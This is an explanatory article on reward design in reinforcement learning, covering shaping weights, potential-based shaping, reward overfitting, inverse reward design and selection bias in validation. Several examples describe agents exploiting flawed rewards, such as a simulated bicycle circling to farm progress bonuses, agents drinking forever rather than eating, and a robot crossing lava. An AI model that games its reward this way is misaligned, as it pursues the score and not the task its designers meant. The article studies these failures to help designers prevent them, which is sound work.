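# Avoiding overfitting of reward functions and shaping weights to validation data in reinforcement learning

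## Reward functions, shaping weights and the scores used to choose them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. A designer has to write the rule that assigns these rewards, called the reward function, and the first version seldom produces the behaviour the designer wanted. Designers therefore usually write several versions, or try several settings of the weights inside one, train a program with each, and keep the version whose program scores best on some test. That version may have scored best because of luck or the peculiarities of the test. If so, it can perform worse than expected when someone trains with it again under slightly different conditions, and researchers then call it overfit.

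### The reward and the task metric

In reinforcement learning, the program that learns is called the agent, or learner, and what it acts on is its environment. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) sets out the standard model. At each step, the agent observes the environment's current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of discounted rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return.

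This model leaves open where the reward function should come from. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed searching for it. They separated the reward, which the agent maximises, from what they called fitness, a score that an outside observer computes from the whole history of the agent's behaviour. Fitness, like the benchmark score in more recent papers, is a task metric, the measure the designer uses to judge the result.

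The first experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how much the best reward function can differ from the fitness score used to choose it. A simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Fitness rises by one for every step on which the animal is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The obvious candidate, which rewarded the animal only for not being hungry, did very poorly. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, and positive amounts for not being hungry. Every reward function that beat the best one that ignored thirst penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. When the reward for not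 being thirsty was too high, agents drank so much that they did not eat often enough.

An agent with unlimited experience could learn from food rewards alone that water matters, but these agents had one finite life and one learning algorithm. The thirst penalty gave them an early signal of something they would otherwise have learned late. In a second experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life, inside boxes it had to open. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes from the start, so agents had already learned to open them when the food arrived. A reward function is therefore good for a particular learner in a particular range of environments, and it may reward things that the task metric ignores.

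### The reward design problem

Later work condenses this into one formula. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for writing rewards, states the reward design problem as

R* = argmax E[ F( A(R) ) ], over all R in a set of candidate rewards.

R is a reward function, A is the learning procedure that trains a policy under R in a given environment, and F is the task metric that scores the trained policy. For example, a robot might have to lift a cube and hold it up for two seconds. R might be the sum of points for reaching, lifting and holding the cube. F is the share of attempts that end in a two-second hold, so eight successes in ten attempts give F = 0.8. The designer wants a high F and doesn't directly care how many reaching points the robot collects.

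The formula describes two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop, A, takes a reward as given and adjusts the policy. The outer loop proposes candidate rewards, sends each through the inner loop, compares the resulting values of F and revises the candidates. People have run the outer loop by hand for as long as the field has existed, and a footnote in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives the joking name for this, "graduate student descent".

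The E in the formula stands for an expected value. Training is random, so two runs with the same reward but different training seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) end in different policies with different scores. Designers can't compute the expected value exactly, so they estimate it from a few runs. Once they use the estimate to choose between candidates, it becomes a validation score.

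In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) observes that each turn of the outer loop requires training an agent to convergence, which makes the process slow and computationally demanding. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example budget of five rounds of ten candidates, with one run of one million steps per candidate, or 50 million steps in all. Five runs per candidate would give steadier estimates of performance, but the same budget would then cover only ten candidates instead of fifty. This makes it tempting to try more candidates with fewer runs each, which makes the estimates less reliable.

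### Shaping terms and their weights

Most rewards in practice are sums. The natural reward for a task is often sparse, paid only on success, and an agent that begins by acting at random may wander for a very long time before it earns anything. Designers therefore add shaping terms, extra rewards that make learning faster or steer behaviour. Consider a wheeled robot that must reach a charging dock ten metres away:

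r = success + w₁ × progress − w₂ × energy

The success term is 10 on arrival. The progress term is the number of metres gained towards the dock during the step, and the energy term is the number of battery units spent, at four units a metre. The shaping weights w₁ and w₂ set how much progress and energy count. Without discounting, a direct 10-metre trip has a return of 10 + 10w₁ − 40w₂, and standing still has a return of 0. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.3, the trip's return is −2, so the best policy is to stay put. Raising w₁ to 0.5 increases the trip's return to 3, although the task is the same.

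A well-known problem with progress bonuses is that an agent can collect them repeatedly without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. After a little over a hundred repetitions, it has more points than it would get by riding directly to the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards the goal and not punished for driving away, rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The wheeled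 robot's reward has the same flaw if its progress term ignores metres lost, because moving a metre forward and a metre back then gives a net gain whenever w₁ is more than eight times w₂.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that closes this loophole. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any rough guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, pay

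bonus(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A short path shows why it works. Let the agent go from A to B to the goal C, where the episode ends. The discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + γ[γΦ(C) − Φ(B)] = γ²Φ(C) − Φ(A).

The terms in Φ(B) cancel, as would those for every intermediate state on a longer path. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of −2, −1 and 0 for A, B and C, the first move gives a bonus of 1.1 and the second gives 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9, for a total of 2. If the agent stays at A for one step before setting off, it receives discounted bonuses of 0.2, 0.99 and 0.81, which also total 2. Every route from A to the goal gets the same total, so the bonus cannot make one route better than another. On a path that never ends, the leftover potential term shrinks towards zero as the discounting accumulates, and the total is still −Φ(A).

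Klassen works through the general proof, which uses the same reasoning. Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Adding the bonus subtracts Φ(s) from Q(s, a) for every action in the state, so the best action stays the best. The same subtraction applies under any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. When γ equals 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach an end state and that the potential there be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

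Klassen fixes the reward in the bicycle example by giving successive positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back now loses 4, so a loop loses 2 points, the same as without the bonus. The fix works because the bonus depends on the change in potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which adds the potential Φ itself at every step. If those values are positive, an agent can collect reward by staying in a promising state without ever finishing.

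The guarantee covers any weight, since multiplying the bonus by w is the same as using wΦ as the potential. Designers still tune w because the theorem concerns the optimal policy, whereas A in the reward design problem returns whatever policy it has reached after limited training. Ng and colleagues tested one potential at full and half strength on a grid world. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without it whose initial estimates of Q are higher by the potential. A larger w therefore changes the initial estimates more, which affects the actions the agent tries first. The ideal potential would be the true optimal value of each state, but training is needed mostly because the designer doesn't know those values.

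Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the classical guarantee assumes a potential that stays fixed during training; potentials that change over time need separate treatment. Potential-based shaping is also unsuitable for terms that should change the best policy. The designer included the robot's energy term because they would accept a slower trip to save battery, and a potential-based version would cancel that preference. But if F counts only arrivals at the dock, the outer loop will set w₂ to whatever value produces the most arrivals, regardless of the designer's wish to save battery.

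### What counts as training, validation and test data

In supervised learning, a program learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples, which the designer splits into training, validation and test data. The program fits its parameters to the training data. The designer compares versions of the program on the validation data, then uses the test data once to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new cases. A reinforcement learning agent usually generates its own experience as it acts, so there may be no collection to split. Reinforcement learning still involves training, validation and testing, but what designers use for each varies.

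| Unit of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Layouts in which the agent practises | Layouts on which the designer compares candidate rewards | Layouts that play no part in any choice |
| Seeds | Random starts of the runs in the search | Scores of those runs, which decide the winner | New runs that retrain from scratch under the winning reward |
| Time periods | Early years of a price history | The following year | The latest year |
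| Tasks | Tasks on which policies learn | Tasks on which the designer adjusts the reward or the method | Tasks that enter only the final report |

For the seeds row, unlike the others, a policy must be trained again with the chosen reward. Re-scoring the winning policy on fresh episodes tests only that policy, so it doesn't show whether the reward would produce another policy as good.

A score is validation data if the designer uses it to choose a reward function or shaping weight. A designer who dislikes the result on the "test" layouts and changes a shaping weight has turned them into validation layouts, even if the files are still labelled "test". Singh and colleagues' experiment with a hungry animal shows why the split between environments matters. They moved the food and water between lives and let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst. If they had kept a single layout and let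 the reward depend on location, the search could have found a reward for standing in the north-east corner, which would have scored well in that layout but failed in layouts with the food elsewhere.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example in which tasks served as validation data. To improve an existing method for automated reward design, the researchers changed one design choice at a time and judged each change on four robot manipulation tasks. They stopped after 24 configurations, with a benchmark score 0.21 higher than the original method's. This was a validation score, because they had used the same four tasks to judge the changes. They then compared the resulting recipe, ERA-U, and a variant of it, ERA-S, with earlier methods on 21 tasks. The two recipes took the top two places, and kept them when the researchers excluded the four development tasks and when they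 excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development.

That is decent evidence that the recipes carry over to other tasks. It is weaker evidence about the individual rewards ERA-S produces, because within each task ERA-S ranks its candidates by the reference reward that comes with that task's environment. The same task can therefore be test data for the recipe and validation data for the reward chosen with it.

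## What it means for a reward function to be overfit

A designer who chooses a reward function by its validation score expects it to do well elsewhere too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give a precise definition of the case where it doesn't. Their unit is the learning context, which consists of a learning algorithm, its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which the designer fixes before training) and an environment. Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tried the reward, and D the wider range of contexts in which someone might use it. Write S(R, D) for the expected task metric of policies trained under R in contexts drawn from D. Then R₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function R₂ for which

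S(R₁, D₁) > S(R₂, D₁) and S(R₁, D) < S(R₂, D).

This means R₁ performs better than R₂ in the contexts the designer tried but worse over the wider range of contexts. The definition follows the one for supervised learning, with reward functions replacing fitted models and learning contexts replacing training and test examples.

The definition compares two reward functions, so a fall in score is not enough to make one overfit. If the new contexts are harder and every candidate's score halves, R₁ may still be the best choice. Whether a reward function is overfit also depends on D, so the claim that it is overfit is incomplete unless it specifies which other contexts matter.

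### What a reward can be fitted to

A reward can depend too closely on any part of the learning context. The wheeled robot's progress weight might be overfit to an algorithm or its hyperparameters, working when the policy changes in small steps but failing when it changes in large ones. The reward for standing in the north-east corner would be overfit to an environment, because it works only while the food is there. A trading agent's penalty for losses, if tuned on a calm year, may be overfit to that period and far too weak for a year with a crash. A period is a kind of environment, but a designer can't sample next year's prices the way they can generate new grid layouts.

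Training seeds need separate treatment because S is an expected value over all seeds. If R₁ scored highest only because its few training runs were lucky, then the first inequality is false, and R₁ was not the better reward even in D₁. This mistake becomes more likely as the designer tries more candidates. More runs in the same context would reveal it, but more runs with one algorithm would not show how R₁ performs with another.

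All of these faults differ from an invalid reward, one whose optimal policy fails at the task. The bicycle that rode in circles had an invalid reward, since circling really did earn the most points. An ideal learner would do the task under any valid reward, even one with which a particular algorithm learns badly. Under an invalid reward, a stronger learner only gets closer to the wrong policy. Booth and colleagues can therefore test validity without any of the learning algorithms under comparison. They compute a near-optimal policy for the reward directly and check whether it scores as well on the task metric as the near-optimal policy for the task itself. (The metric may also be wrong, which is a different problem.)

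### One reward, several learners

To see how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues used a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry animal environment. As in the original, a thirsty agent cannot eat and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, but an episode lasts only 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step.

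A reward function here is a list of four numbers, one for each condition: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Written as a reward function, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues let each number be one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped the combinations that clearly reward staying hungry at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each reward function, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. An agent's score was its total number of non-hungry steps over all episodes, so fast learning counted as well as good final behaviour.

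They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, repeated the training and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is the share of pairs of reward functions that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It equals 1 for identical rankings and is near 0 for unrelated ones.

| Reward functions | Learning contexts compared | Rank correlation |
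|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

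A correlation of 0.12 means that the two rankings agree on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some reward functions had very different results at different discount factors. In 1,000 further runs per setting, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 13,000 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 with 0.8.

The repeat runs also include a clear example of an overfit reward function. With a learning rate of 0.05, the reward [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] averaged about 98,000 and [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] about 87,000. With a rate of 0.25, the first fell to about 54,000 and the second only to about 77,000. If D gives the two rates equal weight, the rewards average 76,000 and 82,000, so a designer who tried only the lower rate would have picked the overfit one. The first reward still performed well when the discount factor changed. At a discount factor of 0.8, it even beat the function that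 had scored highest there in the original ten runs.

The lower half of the table compares Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN is a neural version of Q-learning, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. Each neural algorithm takes minutes to train an agent, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 reward functions, all written by hand by practitioners and valid in easy layouts. The best function differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms. Only A2C and PPO shared the same one, the plain task metric [0, 0, 1, 1].

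The most striking reward function was [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Over 5,000 training episodes, it scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, and the A2C score works out to about one non-hungry step every 47 episodes. Booth and colleagues chose this function because the gap was so large. When they ran it 30 more times with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap shrank by nearly half but was still far too large to be chance.

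The experiments are strong evidence that a reward function can be overfit to a learner, but it is less clear how often this happens, because they cover only one gridworld. With 107 reward functions and ten runs each, only the correlation between PPO and A2C was clearly different from zero, and noise in the scores lowers all the correlations. A good baseline would be the correlation between two batches of runs with the same algorithm, which noise would also keep below 1. The experiments also used only one set of hyperparameters for each neural algorithm, so A2C's failure may have come from its settings rather than the algorithm itself.

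The discount factor helps determine which policy is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward nine steps away counts for only 0.002 of its value, so a reward function that is valid at 0.99 may be invalid at 0.5. The low correlations across discount factors may therefore reflect invalid reward functions as well as overfit ones. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the optimal policy, so the 0.11 in the learning rate row is better evidence of overfitting.

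### What thirty practitioners did

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They recruited 30 participants from four US research universities, most of them doctoral students and all with some background in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could on the Hungry Thirsty task, and could choose the reward function, the algorithm and the hyperparameters. The designers of the ten best agents earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Nearly all of them added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric.

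To look for overfitting, Booth and colleagues retrained agents under every reward function a participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C with fixed settings. They called the final choice overfit if one of the participant's own earlier attempts beat it by 20,000 or more with at least one of the three algorithms. By this test, 15 of 22 participants overfit. (The other eight had tried only one reward function or had submitted one that was invalid even in the easiest layouts.)

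The test requires little evidence to count a reward function as overfit. A margin of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is four steps per 200-step episode. A typical participant had about three discarded reward functions, which gives about nine chances across three algorithms for one of them to come out ahead. More seriously, the test leaves out the algorithm and settings the participant chose, so it never checks whether the final reward was better in the participant's own context, which is the first half of the definition. Someone who simply picked the worse of two rewards would count as having overfit. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged over the three algorithms and checked whether an earlier attempt did better overall, the count was 11 of 24.

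In one participant's case, much of the difference in score between two reward functions may come from scale alone. With DDQN, an early attempt, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], scored 138,092, and the final choice, [−5, 15, 5, 100], scored 1,031. Dividing the final choice by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the early attempt. Multiplying a reward by 100 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes the learner's updates much larger, so a learning rate that suits small rewards may be far too high.

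The results on validity are more reliable because they don't depend on noisy training runs. Of the 30 submitted reward functions, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. Participants knew that the layout would vary and that the reward had to work in every layout.

One of the submissions that failed only in the harder layouts was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], and a rough calculation without discounting shows why. A hungry agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns between 0.45 and 0.5 a step. In the smaller of the study's two grids, food and water are three to nine steps apart, depending on the layout. At three steps, the agent has a 73% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty again, and a cycle of walking, eating until thirsty and returning earns about 0.66 a step. At nine steps, the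 chance falls to 39% and the average to about 0.4, so the agent earns more by staying at the water and never eating.

Recordings of participants thinking aloud point to a cause. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from worst to best and gave each a number to match, as if the reward were a grade for the current state. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, although the agent maximises that total. Ranking "not thirsty" above "not hungry" can make drinking forever the best policy, even though the ranking sounds reasonable.

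Hand-tuned rewards also fail in a more complex task. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing, and saw the return that their weights gave to each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their weights' ranking of the clips matched the expert's, based on the same rank correlation that Booth and colleagues used. Agents trained with these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

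The size of that benefit is very uncertain with groups this small. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Participants watched clips of agents trained with various reward functions but never saw an agent trained on their own weights, so they couldn't have adjusted those weights to suit an algorithm's results. However, the study didn't compare algorithms, and some of the rewards that failed may have been valid ones that the learner handled badly.

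### A new environment can defeat a valid reward

An environment can also expose a weakness in a reward without making the reward invalid. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched automatically for bonuses that would help PPO agents in two gridworld tasks with keys and doors. Each candidate gave the agent four "needs", which it could relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. The bonus at each step was the decrease in a weighted total of these needs. In a third task not used in the search, agents with the selected bonus had an average success rate of 0.457 over training, compared with 0.004 for agents with the task reward alone. The bonus clearly carried over to this task, although only 4 of 20 runs solved it reliably.

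Metoyer then took one of the original tasks and added an action that set every need to zero without penalty. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached with no bonus. Metoyer had publicly registered the prediction of a collapse before running the test, which makes the result more convincing, though the test covers one task and one configuration of PPO.

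Finishing the task was still optimal with the new action, because the bonuses in an episode can't total more than about 0.64, however often the agent uses the action. An agent could collect nearly all of that and the task reward by using the action and then finishing the task, but most of the agents didn't learn to do this. In terms of the definition, D₁ contained no such action, and the plain task reward may be the better choice for a D that includes it.

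### When fitting the algorithm is not a fault

A team that will only ever train with one algorithm seems to have little reason to care how a reward does with others. Singh and colleagues' thirst penalty, for example, was useful because it suited a learner with one short life. *MLREF* (2026), which describes a method for building rewards from reusable modules with a language model, states the reward design problem for a fixed algorithm and environment, so the best reward is by definition the best one for that pair. D is then the same as D₁, the two inequalities contradict each other, and no reward can be overfit.

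This reply holds completely in one common case. If a company trains a policy once and deploys it without further learning, the algorithm never runs again, so the reward's dependence on that algorithm does no harm. The reward's dependence on the training environments still matters, because the deployed policy will keep encountering new ones.

The reply is weaker when people retrain, because the reward may no longer be a good choice after a team changes the learning rate, switches to a newer algorithm or trains for longer. Teams also reuse each other's rewards. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 15 had started their latest reward function from one that someone else had written, and 22 had refined theirs by trial and error.

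Fitting the reward to one algorithm is a fault in research that compares algorithms. If researchers tune a reward with their full algorithm, then remove one component and find that performance drops, they may conclude that the component helps learning. But the reward was tuned with the component present, and the simpler algorithm might do just as well after retuning. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend defining two versions of the reward. One states the task and stays fixed, so that every algorithm faces the same test. The other is a hyperparameter that researchers may tune for each algorithm. They also suggest that automated methods should tune the reward and the other settings together, since most fix the reward before tuning the rest.

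### Reading the written reward as evidence

Defining the reward twice works only if somebody can write down the true task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) assumes instead that the designer's reward is a fallible attempt to express a goal nobody has stated exactly, and treats it as evidence about that goal. Designers write a reward with certain environments in mind, so it is good evidence about what they want in those environments and poor evidence about what they want in others.

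Their method needs a model of how designers come to write the rewards they do. Let φ(ξ) be a list of features of a path ξ, such as the number of grass cells and dirt cells on it, and let the path's reward be the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). The designer wants the true weights w* but writes w̃, after considering a training environment M. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's paths when it follows w̃ in M. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

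P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

So designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in M that is good by their true standard. The number β sets how reliable they are. With β = 0 they write rewards at random, and with a very large β they almost always write one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that any particular weights w are the true ones:

P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

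P(w) is the probability of w before anyone has seen the written reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards the designer might have written, where φ denotes the features each reward would produce in M. It corrects for weights that would make every behaviour look good.

The standard example is a robot that has to reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests it on maps with only dirt, grass and a target, then deploys it on a map that also contains lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that optimizes it literally drives through the lava. In the formula, no path in M crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward the designer might have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w). If the weights were independent beforehand, the written reward narrows down the weights for dirt and grass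 but leaves the robot's beliefs about lava unchanged.

Knowing that the lava weight is uncertain is not enough to keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose that the target is worth 10 and each dirt cell costs 1, and that the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. A short path crosses four dirt cells and one lava cell, and a detour crosses eight dirt cells. The detour is worth 2 whatever the lava weight is. The short path is worth −4, 6 or 16, which averages 6, so a robot that maximises the average still takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a set of plausible weights and choose the path whose worst case is best:

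ξ* = argmax over ξ of min over w of w·φ(ξ).

The worst case is −4 for the short path and 2 for the detour, and the robot goes round.

In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector, only raw sensor readings whose pattern differed by terrain. The method also handled a case where two sensors agreed on the training maps but not on the new one. The written reward relied on one of the sensors, but nothing in the training maps showed it was more reliable than the other, so the robot headed for a target that both recognised. The results were worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target before the robot started to plan.

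Worst-case planning can also make a robot miss good outcomes. The robot in the example would avoid the unfamiliar cell even if the cell held a pot of gold. The choice of path can also depend on where zero reward is set, which is usually arbitrary, so the method's designers had to pick a reference point, and the best one may vary from task to task. The inference requires solving a planning problem for many possible rewards, and it fails if no weighted sum of the chosen features comes close to the true goal.

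Inverse reward design also models the designer's errors as independent. Booth and colleagues' participants made systematic errors, since most of them graded states and ignored how rewards add up. A robot with the wrong model of its designer's mistakes could become confident about the wrong goal. On the other hand, the fall from 83% to 47% valid fits the method's assumption that people's rewards are more reliable in some environments than in others. The method addresses only overfitting to environments. Because it models the robot as a nearly optimal planner, it can't correct for a reward that works with DDQN and fails with A2C.

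### Looking for environments that expose a bad reward

A cautious robot limits the damage from a bad reward but leaves the reward unchanged. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same kind of inference to help the designer fix the reward before deployment. Designers normally revise a reward when they happen to run into an environment where it fails. The method instead searches for such environments and shows them to the designer.

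After each revision, the program updates its beliefs about the true weights. It then takes a sample of possible environments and estimates, for each one, how much the designer's next revision would reduce its uncertainty:

gain(M) = H(w now) − expected H(w after a revision for M).

H is entropy, which is high when many weights remain plausible. An environment has a high gain if the plausible weights lead to different behavior there, because the designer's response will then rule some of them out. The program proposes the environment with the highest gain, the designer adjusts the reward to work there, and the cycle repeats.

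He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, with a reward that weighted six features. In simulations with an artificial designer, their method led to better driving in held-out environments than proposing environments at random or proposing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward made the car crash.

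He and Dragan then ran the comparison with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. There was no known true reward to compare against, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as those against colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Rewards designed with their method led to the fewest violations on average in the held-out environments. In several of the proposed environments that experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In some of these, it narrowly missed another car, which a search for rule violations would not have found.

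Every environment that the program proposes becomes validation data once the designer has revised the reward to suit it. The method widens D₁, but a fair estimate of how well the revised reward works still requires environments that neither the program nor the designer has used. He and Dragan measured their results on such environments. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each round involves a planning problem for every pairing of plausible weights with candidate environments. He and Dragan consider it intractable to replace each planning problem with a full reinforcement learning run. The program can also propose only environments from its collection, so if none of them contains lava, the designer will not see how the robot behaves around lava under the revised reward until the robot is in use.

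## How repeated validation inflates the score of the chosen reward

A designer can test every candidate reward with the right algorithm in the right environments and still overestimate the one they choose. Validation scores depend partly on luck, and a lucky candidate is more likely to score highest. The chosen reward's validation score is therefore too high on average, even if each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate on its own. The selection bias is the difference between that score and what the same reward would score on average in fresh training runs and tests.

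### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose a designer tries K candidate rewards. Candidate i has a true score μᵢ, which is the average task metric it would reach over unlimited runs and tests. Its validation score is

Xᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ,

where the error εᵢ is zero on average. The designer keeps the candidate with the highest X, which we can call i*. The selection bias is then

E[X_i* − μ_i*] = E[ε_i*].

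For a candidate picked at random, this would be zero. Picking the highest X favours candidates with positive errors, so the bias is positive. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to running experiments, call this maximization bias and write it as an inequality:

E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max μᵢ.

On average, the highest validation score is at least as high as the best candidate's true score, and the designer may have picked a worse candidate.

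If 60 settings of a shaping weight all have a true score of 1,000, and the errors in their measured scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50, the highest-scoring setting will score about 1,116 on average. This is because the highest of 60 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean. The extra 116 points are all selection bias, so retraining with the winning weight would give 1,000 on average. The winner would average about 1,028 with two settings, 1,125 with 100 and 1,162 with 1,000. Patterson and colleagues point out that a researcher can report higher and higher performance for an algorithm just by testing more configurations of it.

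Real settings usually differ in quality. Suppose the true scores also vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 50. The validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(50² + 50²) = 70.7, and the winner scores about 1,000 + 2.32 × 70.7 = 1,164. To see how much of this is real, let m be the mean of the true scores, τ their standard deviation and σ the standard deviation of the errors. With normal distributions, a candidate with validation score x has an expected true score of

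m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true score is about 1,082. The search produced 82 points of real improvement and 82 points of selection bias. The best of the 60 true scores is about 1,116 on average, so the search also missed some of the available improvement.

The bias depends heavily on the ratio of τ to σ. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 200 and that of the errors stayed at 50, the bias would be only about 28 points, because differences in true score would usually decide the winner. Selection bias is worst when a designer compares many similar candidates using noisy tests, as is typical when fine-tuning a shaping weight.

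### Which repetition reduces which error

Errors in a validation score come from at least three sources: the training seed, the episodes used to score the policy, and the sample of validation environments, which may happen to suit one candidate better than another. Suppose the designer trains s policies per candidate, tests each in the same e environments and runs m episodes in each environment. If the three sources act independently, the variance of a candidate's error is

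σ²_seed / s + σ²_env / e + σ²_episode / (s × e × m).

The environment term includes only differences that affect candidates unequally. If the environments happen to be easy for every candidate, all the scores go up but the ranking stays the same.

The table shows what each kind of repetition achieves when σ_seed is 40 and the other two are 100.

| Change to the design | Training runs | Environments | Episodes per environment | Standard deviation of the error |
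|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25 | 4 | 46 |
| Four times the episodes | 1 | 25 | 16 | 45 |
| Four times the environments | 1 | 100 | 4 | 42 |
| Four times the training runs | 4 | 25 | 4 | 29 |

Extra episodes take little compute, but they barely help here because they measure the same policy in the same environments. Extra training runs help most, but they also take the most compute. Even with unlimited runs and episodes, the standard deviation would stay at 20 because the designer would still be using the same 25 environments.

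*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this limit with 10,000 simulated experiments in which researchers chose hyperparameters on two of six tasks, picked at random, and then evaluated them on all six. The conclusions varied a lot between experiments even with 100 seeds per choice, and still more with three. In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is particularly vulnerable to environment overfitting and recommend evaluating on several environments drawn from a distribution.

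With a fixed budget, more runs per candidate means fewer candidates. In the earlier example, where τ and σ are both 50, 60 runs could cover 60 candidates once or 15 candidates four times. If all the error comes from training seeds, the top candidate of 60 has a validation score of 1,164 and a true score of 1,082, compared with 1,097 and 1,078 for the top candidate of 15. The chosen rewards are almost equally good, but the selection bias falls from 82 points to 19.

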